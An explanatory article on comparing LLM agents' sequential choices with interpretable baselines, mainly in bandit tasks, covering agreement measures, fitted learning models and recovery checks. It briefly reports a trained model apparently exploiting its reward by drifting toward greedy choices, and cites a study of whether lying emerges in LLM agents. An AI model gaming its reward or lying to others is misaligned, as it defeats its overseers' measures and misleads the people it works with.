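# Interpretable baselines for explaining the sequential decisions of LLM agents

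## What a transparent baseline is and how it is compared with an agent

An LLM agent is a large language model (a neural network that produces text piece by piece) that works in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Such agents book flights, play repeated games and search simulated kitchens. Their choices are computed from billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read the reasons for a choice from these weights. An agent can write an explanation beside an action, but the explanation may not describe what produced the action.

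One way to understand an LLM agent is to compare it with a transparent baseline, a policy simple enough for a person to read and apply, and see where the two agree and differ. The baseline may be a fixed rule, a small learning model with two or three adjustable numbers, a short program, a state machine (a diagram of stages and the moves between them) or a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action). For example, if an agent in a gambling task nearly always repeats a choice that won and changes one that lost, a person who knows that rule can usually predict its next choice. It is harder to tell whether that person also knows why the agent behaves this way.

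### The agent loop

*From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a household task in a text simulator. The agent has to clean a tomato and put it on the shelf by the stove. The opening observation mentions a refrigerator, a washbasin, a microwave and two shelves. The agent opens the refrigerator, the simulator lists its contents, including a tomato, and the agent uses that list to choose its next action. This continues until the agent finishes or runs out of steps. The agent gets a score only at the end, for instance 1 if the clean tomato is on the right shelf.

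An agent's history is everything it has received and done up to some point. Its policy is the rule, explicit or implicit, that gives the probability π(a | h) of each action a for each history h. An LLM agent has a policy even if no one could ever write it down, because it takes each action in a certain proportion of cases when given the same history many times. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and outcomes in one run.

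Those proportions depend on both the language model and the harness, meaning the tools, prompts and control code through which the model acts. τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer-service requests for an airline and a shop, comes with four interchangeable harnesses. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), one of them ends the run when the model writes a malformed tool call, while another lets it continue. So a baseline has to explain the policy of a model in a particular harness.

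Many methods for explaining AI systems were developed for single decisions, such as classifying one image. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues define the sequential case as a series of related choices towards some objective, where each may depend on earlier choices, current observations and expected future states. They point out that a list of the features behind one action leaves out how the action serves the longer aim and how the agent expects to handle the consequences. A simpler difficulty is that an agent's own actions determine many of its inputs, whereas the experimenter picks the inputs to an image classifier. For example, an agent that never opens the refrigerator never has to decide what to do with the tomato inside. Two agents with almost identical policies can therefore choose differently at one step and face different problems from then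 on.

Mistakes carry over from earlier steps to later ones in the same way. In another of Kaur and colleagues' runs, an agent built on Llama-2 had to put a roll of paper next to the toilet. It sensibly went to the toilet and searched the shelves, but then began issuing actions on a drawer that did not exist, and the run failed. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of drift in the logs of an agent using OpenAI's o4-mini on the airline tasks of τ-bench. A second model, GPT-5, read the logs and judged that the agent had lost track of the state of the task in 53 percent of the failed runs and 19 percent of the successful ones. They call the pattern "slow failure", in which early steps look reasonable while small inconsistencies build up until some later action cannot be repaired. On a web-browsing test, a GPT-4.1 agent seemed to fail faster,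 through one wrong choice of tool, but only two of its 33 runs succeeded, so there were few successes to compare with the failures. Both results are correlations from a single judge model, but they suggest that the step at which a run visibly breaks may be a poor place to look for the cause.

### What a baseline is for

Researchers use transparent baselines for three jobs, and a baseline that does one of them well can be useless for another.

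The simplest use of a transparent baseline is to show what the task produces regardless of who is making the decisions. This idea has a long history in agent-based simulation, where researchers give simple rules to many simulated actors and observe how the group behaves. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Once a budget constraint stopped the programs from trading at a loss, the market's efficiency rose close to 100 percent. An efficient market is therefore weak evidence of skilled traders. *The Predictive Power of Zero Intelligence in Financial Markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2003) applied the idea to data from the London Stock Exchange. A model of random order placement explained 96 percent of the variation in the gap between buying and selling prices across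 eleven stocks.

LLM agents need the same check. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38 percent of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6 percent of its shop tasks. It passes when the right response is to refuse a refund, for example, because the database should then stay unchanged. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a slightly lower figure for the shop, 5 tasks out of 115. The o4-mini agent that Chaduvula and colleagues studied completed 56 percent of the airline tasks, only 18 points more than the agent that does nothing. Such a baseline can also expose a bad measure. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, includes a script that presses random valid keys. The script passed several of the behavioural patterns in the scoring too easily, so the developers tightened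 two of them, dropped one and replaced another.

Researchers can also classify an agent by comparing it with several baselines, each a known policy, and reporting which one it most resembles. The method comes largely from cognitive modelling, in which psychologists write rival hypotheses about a person's choices as small mathematical models and compare them on the same data. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, give a typical set of models for a choice between slot machines. One chooses at random, perhaps with a bias to one side. Another stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss, with occasional slips. A third gradually learns what each machine is worth, a fourth tends to repeat its earlier choices, and a fifth combines the third and fourth. The comparison can only identify the best of the models tested, and there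 are always infinitely many others. The same approach works for whole groups. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, ran the same resource game with LLM agents and with agents whose preferences were fixed, which gave them an interpretable baseline for the LLM agents.

The most ambitious use of a transparent baseline is to stand in for the agent. Researchers train a simple model called a surrogate, often a decision tree, to imitate the agent so that people can read the surrogate instead. This approach comes from explainable reinforcement learning, which studies how to explain systems that learn by trial and error. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers can either build an agent with a readable policy from the start or convert an opaque policy into a readable one afterwards.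 Only the second option is available for an existing LLM agent. Milani and colleagues warn that the resulting explanation describes the approximation, not the original policy. The surrogate has also learned only from situations in the agent's record, so it may go wrong in new ones.

Whatever a baseline is used for, it matters whether it was fitted to the agent's choices. A reference algorithm is fixed in advance, while a fitted model has parameters that the researcher estimates from those choices, such as how fast the agent learns or how often it slips. Agreement with a reference algorithm is more striking because the algorithm was not adjusted to match the agent. A fitted model can describe degrees and differences that a fixed rule misses, but its adjustable parameters also make it easier to fit any set of choices. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter for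 every choice, set to the choice made, which fits the data perfectly but cannot predict new choices.

### Measuring agreement: six rounds

Suppose an agent chooses six times between two options, A and B, and each choice wins or loses. The table gives its record and what three simple rules predict from round 2 on.

| Round | Agent's choice | Outcome | Keep a choice that won, change one that lost | Always A | Repeat the last choice |
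|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | win | – | – | – |
| 2 | A | loss | A (hit) | A (hit) | A (hit) |
| 3 | A | win | B (miss) | A (hit) | A (hit) |
| 4 | A | loss | A (hit) | A (hit) | A (hit) |
| 5 | B | loss | B (hit) | A (miss) | A (miss) |
| 6 | A | win | A (hit) | A (hit) | B (miss) |

One-step agreement is the share of the agent's choices that a baseline predicts correctly when given the agent's actual history. Even after a wrong prediction, the baseline predicts the next round from the agent's real choice and its outcome, not from its own guess. On this measure, "keep a choice that won, change one that lost" and "always A" each score 4 out of 5, and "repeat the last choice" scores 3 out of 5.

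The two rules tie, although the keep-or-change rule depends entirely on feedback and "always A" ignores it. They disagree only in rounds 3 and 5, each time after a loss on A, and each is right once. In the other three rounds both correctly predict A, so those rounds cannot show which rule better describes the agent. The keep-or-change rule's score of four out of five therefore does not establish that the agent uses feedback.

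Agreement also counts every mismatch equally, although some barely affect the outcome and others make the run fail. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) therefore grades a surrogate partly by how much worse its actions are than the original policy's.

A finer measure is likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the choices the agent made. This requires a model that assigns probabilities, so suppose that an agent follows a rule with probability 0.9 in each round and does the opposite with probability 0.1. Four hits and one miss then have likelihood 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0656. The fifth root of that, 0.58, is the likelihood per choice, compared with 0.5 for guessing. "Repeat the last choice", with three hits and two misses, has a likelihood of 0.37 per choice. This is worse than guessing, even though the rule is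 right more often than not, because relative to guessing, the two misses lower the likelihood more than the three hits raise it. The two leading rules still tie, because with the probability fixed at 0.9, the likelihood depends only on the number of hits.

The 0.9 was arbitrary. A researcher could instead estimate it from the five choices, which gives 0.8 for either leading rule and raises the likelihood to 0.61 per choice. But this uses the same choices to fit the number and to test it. Held-out likelihood avoids this by scoring a model only on choices that weren't used to fit it. Suppose the researcher fits on rounds 2 to 4 and scores on rounds 5 and 6. The keep-or-change rule was right in two of the first three, so its estimate is 0.67, and it gets both later rounds right. "Always A" was right in all three, so its estimate is 1, which gives the B in round 5 a probability of zero. This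 breaks the tie, but the result is unreliable because it depends on a single choice. Real comparisons need far more data. Even then, a perfect model would not reach a likelihood of 1 if the agent makes different choices when given the same history again. This limit is known as the noise ceiling.

Both of these measures test the baseline on the agent's history at every step. In a rollout comparison, the baseline does the task by itself, building up its own history of choices and results, and the researcher compares its complete runs with the agent's. Suppose A wins 75 percent of the time and B 25 percent. "Always A" picks A in every round. The keep-or-change rule switches after 25 percent of the rounds in which it picks A and 75 percent of those in which it picks B, so in the long run it picks A 75 percent of the time. A few hundred rounds would easily be enough to tell the two rules apart.

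Rollouts can overturn a ranking based on prediction. Wilson and Collins retell an example from *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, 2017), in which a simulated learner faces a task where the good option turns bad partway through. A model that just repeats earlier choices predicts the learner better than the keep-or-change rule does, because learners often repeat themselves. But when the repeating model plays the task on its own, it never reacts to the reversal, and that reaction was the behaviour that needed explaining. Wilson and Collins would discard this model despite its better fit. They would also be dissatisfied with the keep-or-change rule, since its poorer fit suggests that it is missing something.

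Some real agents come close to "always A". *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports an experiment in which DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 chose 100 times between two planets that paid out with the same 75 and 25 percent odds. At the least random output setting, DeepSeek switched after 2 percent of its losses, Gemini after 1 percent and GPT-4.1 after 10 percent. A rule that ignores feedback would predict nearly all of those choices. Feedback may still have had an effect, though. When both planets paid 25 percent of the time, the models nearly always started with planet X and most runs settled heavily on one planet, yet Gemini chose planet Y 39 percent of the time. It must have moved away from X in many runs, probably because of early losses, and an effect limited to the first few rounds would barely change an average over 100.

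A model can predict an agent's choices well on new data without using the information the agent relied on. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players choosing among four slot machines with drifting payoffs. In one condition, their choices depended only on rewards and some random noise. A Llama model fine-tuned on these choices without seeing any rewards reached a held-out likelihood of about 0.62 per choice, compared with 0.68 when rewards were included and 0.25 for guessing. This is possible because past choices reflect the rewards that led to them.

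The direct test is to change the feedback, which is easy with an LLM agent because the experimenter can edit the history before the agent sees it. The experimenter can change the loss in round 4 to a win and ask for the fifth choice again, enough times to average out the agent's own variation. "Always A" predicts A under either history, while the keep-or-change rule predicts B after the loss and A after the win.

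## Bandit tasks: standard algorithms and fitted learning models

Choosing between the two planets in Wang and colleagues' experiment is a bandit task, named after the one-armed bandit, an old term for a slot machine. An agent faces several options, called arms. In the simplest version, each arm gives a reward with its own fixed probability, which the agent does not know. In every round the agent picks one arm and sees only that arm's result. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible over all the rounds.

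An agent that always picks the arm that looks best (exploitation) may never discover a better one, but trying the other arms (exploration) means giving up some reward. Regret, the usual measure of failure, is the reward an agent loses compared with choosing the best arm from the start.

Bandit tasks suit transparent baselines because an agent's whole history is a list of choices and payoffs. A researcher can give any algorithm the same information the LLM agent had and see what the algorithm would have chosen.

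### Four standard algorithms

If arm A has given a reward on 6 of 10 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2, four standard algorithms would choose the next arm as follows.

- Greedy tries each arm once and from then on picks the arm with the highest average payoff so far. Here that is A, with 0.6 against 0.5.
- Epsilon-greedy does the same, except that with a small probability ε it picks an arm at random. If ε is 0.1, it picks B 5 percent of the time.
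- Upper confidence bound, or UCB, adds a bonus for arms it has tried less often. One common version scores each arm as its average payoff plus C × √(ln t / N), where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the arm has been tried, and C sets the size of the bonus. With C at 0.5, A scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85 and B scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, so UCB picks B.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payoff rate, draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. If it starts by treating every payoff rate as equally likely, B wins the draw 38 percent of the time.

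Greedy can permanently stop choosing the best arm. Suppose two arms give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and greedy has tried each once. The probability that the better arm gave no reward and the worse arm gave one is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Greedy then never returns to the better arm, whose average is 0, because the worse arm's first reward keeps its average above 0 however often it fails later. With four worse arms instead of one, the probability of such a start rises to about 0.35, because only one of the four has to give a reward. Later bad luck can cause further failures.

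### Why early LLM agents looked greedy

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave a task of this kind to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*. These models date from 2023, so the results are dated, but later studies use the same measures. The main task lasted 100 rounds and had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent. The prompts varied in five ways, including whether they hinted at the need to explore, whether they showed past results as a raw list or as an average for each button, and whether they let the model reason before answering.

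The payoffs were too noisy to show which methods explored well. On a scale where 0 is a bad button's average payoff and 1 is the best button's, GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had a median score of 0.63 over ten runs, which made it look like a better explorer than UCB (0.55) or Thompson sampling (0.47).

Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour that would do lasting harm to performance. Their first measure counts suffix failures, which are runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm again after a given round, here the halfway point. Unless it tries that arm again, the agent cannot discover its mistake, however long it plays. The second measure, the minimum fraction, is the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averaged over runs. Multiplied by the number of arms, it is 1 when an agent spreads its choices evenly, and it should fall over time as a good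 agent stops choosing the bad arms. The table gives both measures for 100 rounds, along with the share of rounds in which the agent chose an arm with the highest average so far.

| Agent | Suffix failures | Minimum fraction × 5 | Rounds on an arm with the highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
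| GPT-4, averages supplied | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| GPT-4, asked for probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, exploration hint, averages and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

Most configurations looked greedy because their runs fell into two groups. In some runs, the agent found the best button early and nearly always chose it. In the rest, it settled on a worse button after a few rounds and stopped gathering the information that could have corrected the mistake. The same problem appeared in a longer experiment of 500 rounds, where GPT-4 with the basic prompt had suffix failures in more than 60 percent of its 20 runs and earned much less than UCB and Thompson sampling.

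Yet with the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose a button with the highest average in only 52 percent of rounds, less often than UCB did. It tended to stay with one button for long stretches even when another had a better record. It also neglected buttons more than greedy did. Greedy's 0.05 corresponds to only the compulsory first try in 100 rounds, while GPT-4's 0.03 means that in some runs it never tried one of the buttons. So GPT-4 resembled greedy in a rollout comparison but not in one-step agreement. When the prompt supplied the averages, GPT-4 followed greedy in 99 percent of rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reject the idea that most of the GPT-4 agents were simply greedy.

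They also asked for a single choice after a prepared history of 30 rounds, and found the results hard to interpret. UCB chose an arm with the highest average reward in 84 percent of histories made of random choices, but in only 55 percent of histories produced by Thompson sampling. An agent's one-step agreement with the greedy algorithm therefore depends heavily on how the history was generated. Two GPT-3.5 configurations that failed badly in complete runs scored within the range of the good algorithms on this test.

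Only one configuration succeeded on the main task: GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a table of averages and a strong reminder to reason first. It kept succeeding across 40 longer runs of 200 rounds, with suffix failures in 3 percent of them. Replacing the averages with a raw list raised the suffix failure rate to 12 percent.

An agent built around a good algorithm can still be greedy. In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) wrote Thompson sampling into the harness, using separate GPT-4o calls to update the record of each arm, draw a plausible payoff rate for each arm and pick the arm with the highest draw. They used the same five-arm task. When the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) of the drawing step was 1 or below, the draws in many runs favoured the arm with the most successes. At 1.2, the agent explored much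 more like Thompson sampling and had less regret over 100 rounds than the classic algorithm, although this result is based on 20 runs.

### Agents trained on bandits

In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two small Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, to play five-arm bandits. In one method, the model learned to copy worked UCB calculations. Others used reinforcement learning; in one version the reward was the arm's payoff, and in another the model earned a point whenever its choice matched UCB's. Training runs lasted 50 rounds and test runs lasted 300.

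The larger model trained to match UCB chose the best arm in 86 percent of rounds, compared with 81 percent for UCB and 63 percent for the same model before training. But in 9.4 percent of its runs it never chose that arm after round 150, compared with 4.7 percent for UCB, 25 percent for greedy and none for the model before training. With 64 runs each, the difference from UCB is six runs against three, which is weak evidence by itself.

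The model's written reasoning suggests a cause. In 98 percent of cases, the model used a formula that resembles UCB's but has the bonus C × √(ln(N + 1) / N), which omits the total number of rounds, t. With C at 0.5, UCB's bonus for an arm tried once is 0.99 at round 50 and 1.19 at round 300, so UCB eventually tries the arm again. In the learned formula, the bonus stays at 0.42, so a single bad payoff can rule the arm out permanently.

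Chen and colleagues tested this formula against the model's choices rather than relying on the model's own account. The formula predicted those choices better than true UCB did, although the model often miscalculated the logarithm. When the model departed from the formula, it took the greedy option more than 86 percent of the time. They think the reward encouraged this. Late in a run, UCB itself nearly always picks the arm with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the points by always picking that arm.

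### A learning model with two adjustable numbers

The algorithms so far have no parameters fitted to the agent's choices. The most common fitted model for bandits has two such parameters. It combines the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which describes how the agent learns what each arm is worth, with the softmax rule, which turns those values into choice probabilities.

The Rescorla-Wagner rule updates the value V of the chosen arm after each payoff r:

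V ← V + A(r − V)

The difference r − V is the agent's surprise. The learning rate A, between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves towards the latest payoff. The values of the other arms stay the same.

For two arms X and Y, the softmax rule gives

P(X) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(V_X − V_Y)))

The parameter τ is the inverse temperature. When τ is 0, the agent ignores the values and chooses at random, and as τ grows, the agent picks the higher-valued arm more reliably. This parameter describes the agent's choices and is separate from the language model's temperature setting.

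Suppose A is 0.2, τ is 5 and both values start at 0. An agent picks X and wins, picks X again and loses, then picks Y and loses. After the win, V_X is 0 + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.2. After the loss on X, it is 0.2 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.16. The loss on Y leaves V_Y at 0. The difference between the two values, 0.16, multiplied by τ is 0.8, so the probability of choosing X next is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69.

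Wang and colleagues fitted this model to the choices from their planet experiment, in which each LLM played 200 runs of 100 rounds under every condition. The prompt described the LLM as a space explorer looking for gold and listed the earlier trips and their results. The LLM was to reply with a single letter, X or Y, to choose a planet. Either both planets gave a reward 25 percent of the time, or X did so 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent.

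There were four decoding settings, which control how a model's output probabilities are turned into an output. Each combined a temperature with a top-p value, which restricts the choice to the most likely outputs. The strict setting, used for the results in the table, had temperature 0 and top-p 0.5. The other three had temperature 1 with top-p 0.5, temperature 1 with top-p 1, and temperature 2 with top-p 1.

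| | DeepSeek | Gemini-2.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal planets: switched after a loss | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Equal planets: runs with at least 80% of choices on one planet | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Unequal planets: switched after a loss | 2% | 1% | 10% |
| Unequal planets: chose the better planet | 95% | 98% | 96% |

The models hardly ever switched planets after a win. People in an earlier experiment with equal planets had divided their choices almost evenly. More random settings weakened the models' pattern, most of all for Gemini on the unequal planets. At temperature 2, Gemini switched after 51 percent of losses and 32 percent of wins, and its total fell from 74 wins to 50. Most of the drop came from choosing the better planet only 65 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 percent of outputs and could directly account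 for only about two of the lost wins.

Rigid behaviour did little to lower scores in either task. When the planets were equal, any strategy, including staying on one planet, would win about 25 times per 100 rounds, and all three models did. In the unequal task, the better planet was always X, which the models nearly always tried first. A version with Y as the better planet would have been a harder test.

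For the equal planets, group estimates of the learning rate were between 0.09 and 0.22, and estimates of τ were between 4.998 and 5. For the unequal planets, learning rates were between 0.17 and 0.33, and τ was again almost 5, except for Gemini at temperature 2, where it was 0.93. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. On this account, a little early luck gives one option a slightly higher estimated value, the model then almost always chooses that option, and it learns too slowly from later losses to reverse the difference.

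### Is it determinism, the cap or habit?

Wang and colleagues limited τ to a maximum of 5, and nearly every estimate reached that limit. Whether 5 is high depends on the size of the rewards. The prompt mentions 100 gold coins, but the totals are about 25 per 100 rounds, so the analysis counted a win as 1. If the learning model used the same coding, the value of a planet that pays a quarter of the time stays around 0.25. When the other planet's value is 0, the model with τ = 5 repeats its choice with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1.25)) = 0.78.

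Under the strict setting, DeepSeek repeated its choice after about 97 percent of its losses. With τ at its cap of 5, the model matches that rate only if the value difference is 0.70. Even at the highest estimated learning rate, 0.22, a planet would have to win nine times in a row to be worth that much after its next loss. At the cap, the model therefore predicts about seven times as many switches after losses as DeepSeek made.

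So an estimate of 5 shows that the best value of τ is at or above the upper limit, and doesn't measure how deterministic DeepSeek is. With a difference of 0.25, τ would have to be about 14. The cap may have distorted the learning rates too, because when τ cannot rise, the model can only fit persistence after a loss by letting values fall slowly. Wilson and Collins warn that nonsensical parameter values may mean that a model is missing something important, and an estimate stuck at its limit may mean the same.

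An obvious candidate for the missing part is habit, which psychologists call perseveration. It is the tendency to repeat a choice regardless of the reward it gave. A simple model of habit adds a constant h to τ(V_X − V_Y) when X was the last choice and subtracts h when Y was. With τ at 5 and a difference of 0.25, an h of 2.2 gives a repeat probability of 97 percent. An h of 3.5 also gives 97 percent when values have no influence at all, so the repeat rate alone cannot show whether choices come from habit alone or from habit and values together.

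In the same study, 97 percent of DeepSeek's runs had at least 80 percent of choices on one planet. If DeepSeek had repeated its previous choice 97 percent of the time regardless of the round, its two or three switches per run could have fallen anywhere in the 100 rounds, and fewer than half of its runs would have reached that level. Most switching must therefore have happened near the start or the end of a run, and the start is more plausible.

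A very simple rule comes close to this. The agent switches planets after every loss until its first win, then stays on the winning planet permanently. When the planets are equally good, an agent has three losses on average before its first win, so it would switch after about three of roughly 75 losses, or 4 percent. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 3 percent. Greedy behaves similarly, since a planet with one win always has a better average than a planet with none. But the rule is too strict, because in about a third of DeepSeek's and Gemini's runs, the model still chose both planets after the opening rounds.

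The rounds before the first win would be the most informative, because the explanations disagree there. Both values start at 0 and stay there after a loss, so the Rescorla-Wagner model predicts an even split until the first win, however large τ is. A constant habit predicts repetition, and the simple rule predicts a switch. Wilson and Collins describe a fourth possibility, the choice kernel, which is a running record of recent choices that is updated like a value. Habit then starts weak and grows with each repetition, so the choice kernel also allows early switches followed by persistence. Wang and colleagues have published the data for every run, so these rounds can be checked without a new experiment.

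Their account is not quite consistent. They write in the results that the estimates near 5 reflect genuine determinism, not distortion by the boundary. But they later suggest, as a future direction, that adding perseveration, or a separate allowance for lapses and format errors, may reveal whether a misspecified model causes the ceiling. The arithmetic better supports this more cautious statement.

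### Curiosity and habit as separate terms

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted a model that does include habit. Each arm's score is

β × (Q + φS + ρ × repeat)

Q is the payoff the agent expects from the arm, and S is its uncertainty about that payoff. "Repeat" is 1 if the agent chose this arm last time and 0 otherwise. The softmax rule turns the scores into probabilities. A low β means random exploration. A positive φ means directed exploration, which is a preference for arms the agent knows little about. A positive ρ means perseveration.

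In a task with two stable arms and ten rounds per game, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 chose more randomly than the 45 human participants, and showed less directed exploration and less perseveration. Asking the models to think out loud generally made them less random and more likely to choose uncertain arms. In a second task, with four arms whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, thinking out loud raised φ for Gemini and DeepSeek, but φ stayed negative, so they still tended to avoid the most uncertain arms. Unlike people, the models showed no consistent perseveration in this task.

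These agents look quite different from the rigid ones in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models, payoffs and ways of presenting the history, so they do not contradict each other, but their differing results make it hard to generalize about how LLMs behave in bandit tasks.

As a control in the same study, Zhang and colleagues fitted their model to choices by UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy. None of these algorithms has a habit, yet the fits gave all three a positive perseveration term, ρ. The algorithms repeat an arm because it still has the best score, and the fitted model, whose learning rule differs slightly from theirs, attributes part of this repetition to habit. A positive ρ in an LLM agent could arise in the same way, so a positive ρ alone does not establish habit. Other parts of the fit were more reassuring, with UCB showing strong directed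 exploration and epsilon-greedy looking more random as ε increased.

Changing the task can separate habit from value more directly. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent presses one of four buttons each round and sees red or green. One button shows red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. After 2 to 15 presses, the agent has to name the unusual button. Unlike in an ordinary bandit, the presses earn nothing and only provide evidence. The experimenter blocks zero to three buttons each round. When an agent's favourite button is blocked, it has to choose among the rest, and its choice shows whether it is following the evidence.

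Guiomar and colleagues fitted a model with terms for repeating the last press, memory, fixed preferences and attention to blocked buttons. The repetition term was largest in several of the weakest LLMs and tended to shrink when an LLM reasoned at length. Across eight LLMs, reasoning reduced losses from bad final answers by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from badly chosen presses by only 3.0. Every LLM chose its presses less well than people did. On held-out choices, the fitted model beat a baseline that used only how often each agent made each choice, for all 38 agents and conditions. The study also compares the fitted values with activity inside one of the networks, evidence that belongs with the tests of recovered rules.

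### Three fixed players

Researchers can also study habit and learning without fitting a model. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compares GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and people with three fixed rules. The recency player picks whichever option paid more in the last round. The fictitious player, named after a method for solving games called fictitious play, picks the option with the higher average so far. The win-stay lose-shift player follows the keep-or-change rule from the six-round example and counts any positive payoff as a win. Unlike in an ordinary bandit, the agents also saw what the other option would have paid.

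Averaged over four tasks of 100 rounds, the recency player matched 78 to 91 percent of the LLM agents' choices and 67 percent of people's. The fictitious player matched 51 to 67 percent of the LLM agents' choices and 65 percent of people's. The overall choice rates did not show this difference between LLM agents and people, since both acted as if they gave too little weight to rare events, such as a loss of 10 that happened a tenth of the time. But the LLM agents reacted strongly to such a loss in the next round and hardly at all in the round after that. People were least sensitive to it three rounds afterwards, and then their sensitivity grew again.

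The averages also hide a case in which the format of the history changed which player was closest to GPT-4o mini. In the second task, option A always gave 0, while B usually gave −1 and occasionally 10. The win-stay lose-shift player treats payoffs of 0 and −1 as losses, so it alternates between A and B except after a rare win. The recency player mostly picks A. When GPT-4o mini received the history as an ordinary chat, win-stay lose-shift matched 92 percent of its choices and recency only 56 percent. When each prompt listed the complete history, the figures were 44 and 76 percent.

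### The same name for different numbers

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which an agent draws cards from four decks. Two decks offer larger immediate rewards but return less over time than the other two. All five LLMs did better than the 120 people tested, and all but GPT-4o came close to the standard algorithms UCB and epsilon-greedy. Fitted parameters only have meaning within their model, and in the learning model fitted here, the LLMs had higher learning rates than people and chose the deck with the highest learned value more consistently.

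The high learning rates in Li and colleagues' study and the low ones in Wang and colleagues' study both describe agents for which old outcomes continue to matter, because the two models define the learning rate differently. In Li and colleagues' model, the values of the decks decay over time and the learning rate A sets how much of the old value survives each round, so they read a high A as stronger reliance on accumulated past outcomes. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a high A instead means that the latest outcome largely replaces what came before.

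### Parameter recovery and model recovery

Before interpreting a fitted parameter, a researcher should check that the fitting procedure can recover known values. In this check, called parameter recovery, the researcher chooses parameter values, simulates agents that follow the model with those values, fits the model to the simulated choices and compares the estimates with the chosen values. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 simulated players in the 300-round task. The estimated group averages of β, φ and ρ were all within 2 percent of the true averages.

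However, they had set those true values to resemble people's, and recovery can fail elsewhere. For example, a very rigid agent with a 97 percent chance of repeating its choice after a loss has a 10 percent chance of never switching after a loss in a run with 75 losses. If the chance of repeating is 99 percent, the chance of never switching is 47 percent. With a value difference of 0.25, τ is about 14 for the first agent and about 18 for the second, but a run without switches is compatible with both values and any higher one. At the other extreme, Guiomar and colleagues found that their memory parameter was hard to estimate for agents that chose almost at random, because choices that barely depend on memory carry little information about how it works.

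Model recovery applies the same idea to the choice between models. The researcher simulates agents from every candidate model, fits all the candidates to each set of choices, and counts how often the model that generated the choices fits best. If simulated habit-followers are often classified as value-learners, then the same classification of an LLM agent is weak evidence that it learns values.

Some tasks make it impossible to recover which rule an agent follows, however much data is collected. In Horowitz and Plonsky's fourth task, exactly one of the two options gave a reward in each round, so recency and win-stay lose-shift both repeat a rewarded choice and switch after an unrewarded one. In the chat format, both rules matched 100 percent of the choices of GPT-4o mini and of Gemini. The second task separates the two rules within a few rounds.

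Recovery tests also assume that one of the candidate models generated the data, so researchers still need to compare the fitted model's rollouts with the real agent's behavior. Wilson and Collins fitted a state-based model to two simulated learners, one that used the task's state and one that ignored it. When they ran the fitted model by itself, it reproduced the first learner's learning curve but not the second's.

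Complex models also need this check. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tests Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, on a two-armed bandit whose better arm became the worse one after 50 rounds. When Centaur played the task by itself, its shift away from the formerly better arm was weak and varied widely, and in some runs it did not shift at all.

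## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: matching choices to known strategies

In a repeated game, unlike in a bandit task, the agent's payoff also depends on another player, who may respond to what the agent has done. The most studied game of this kind is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and decades of research on it have produced simple, named strategies that researchers can compare with an LLM agent's choices.

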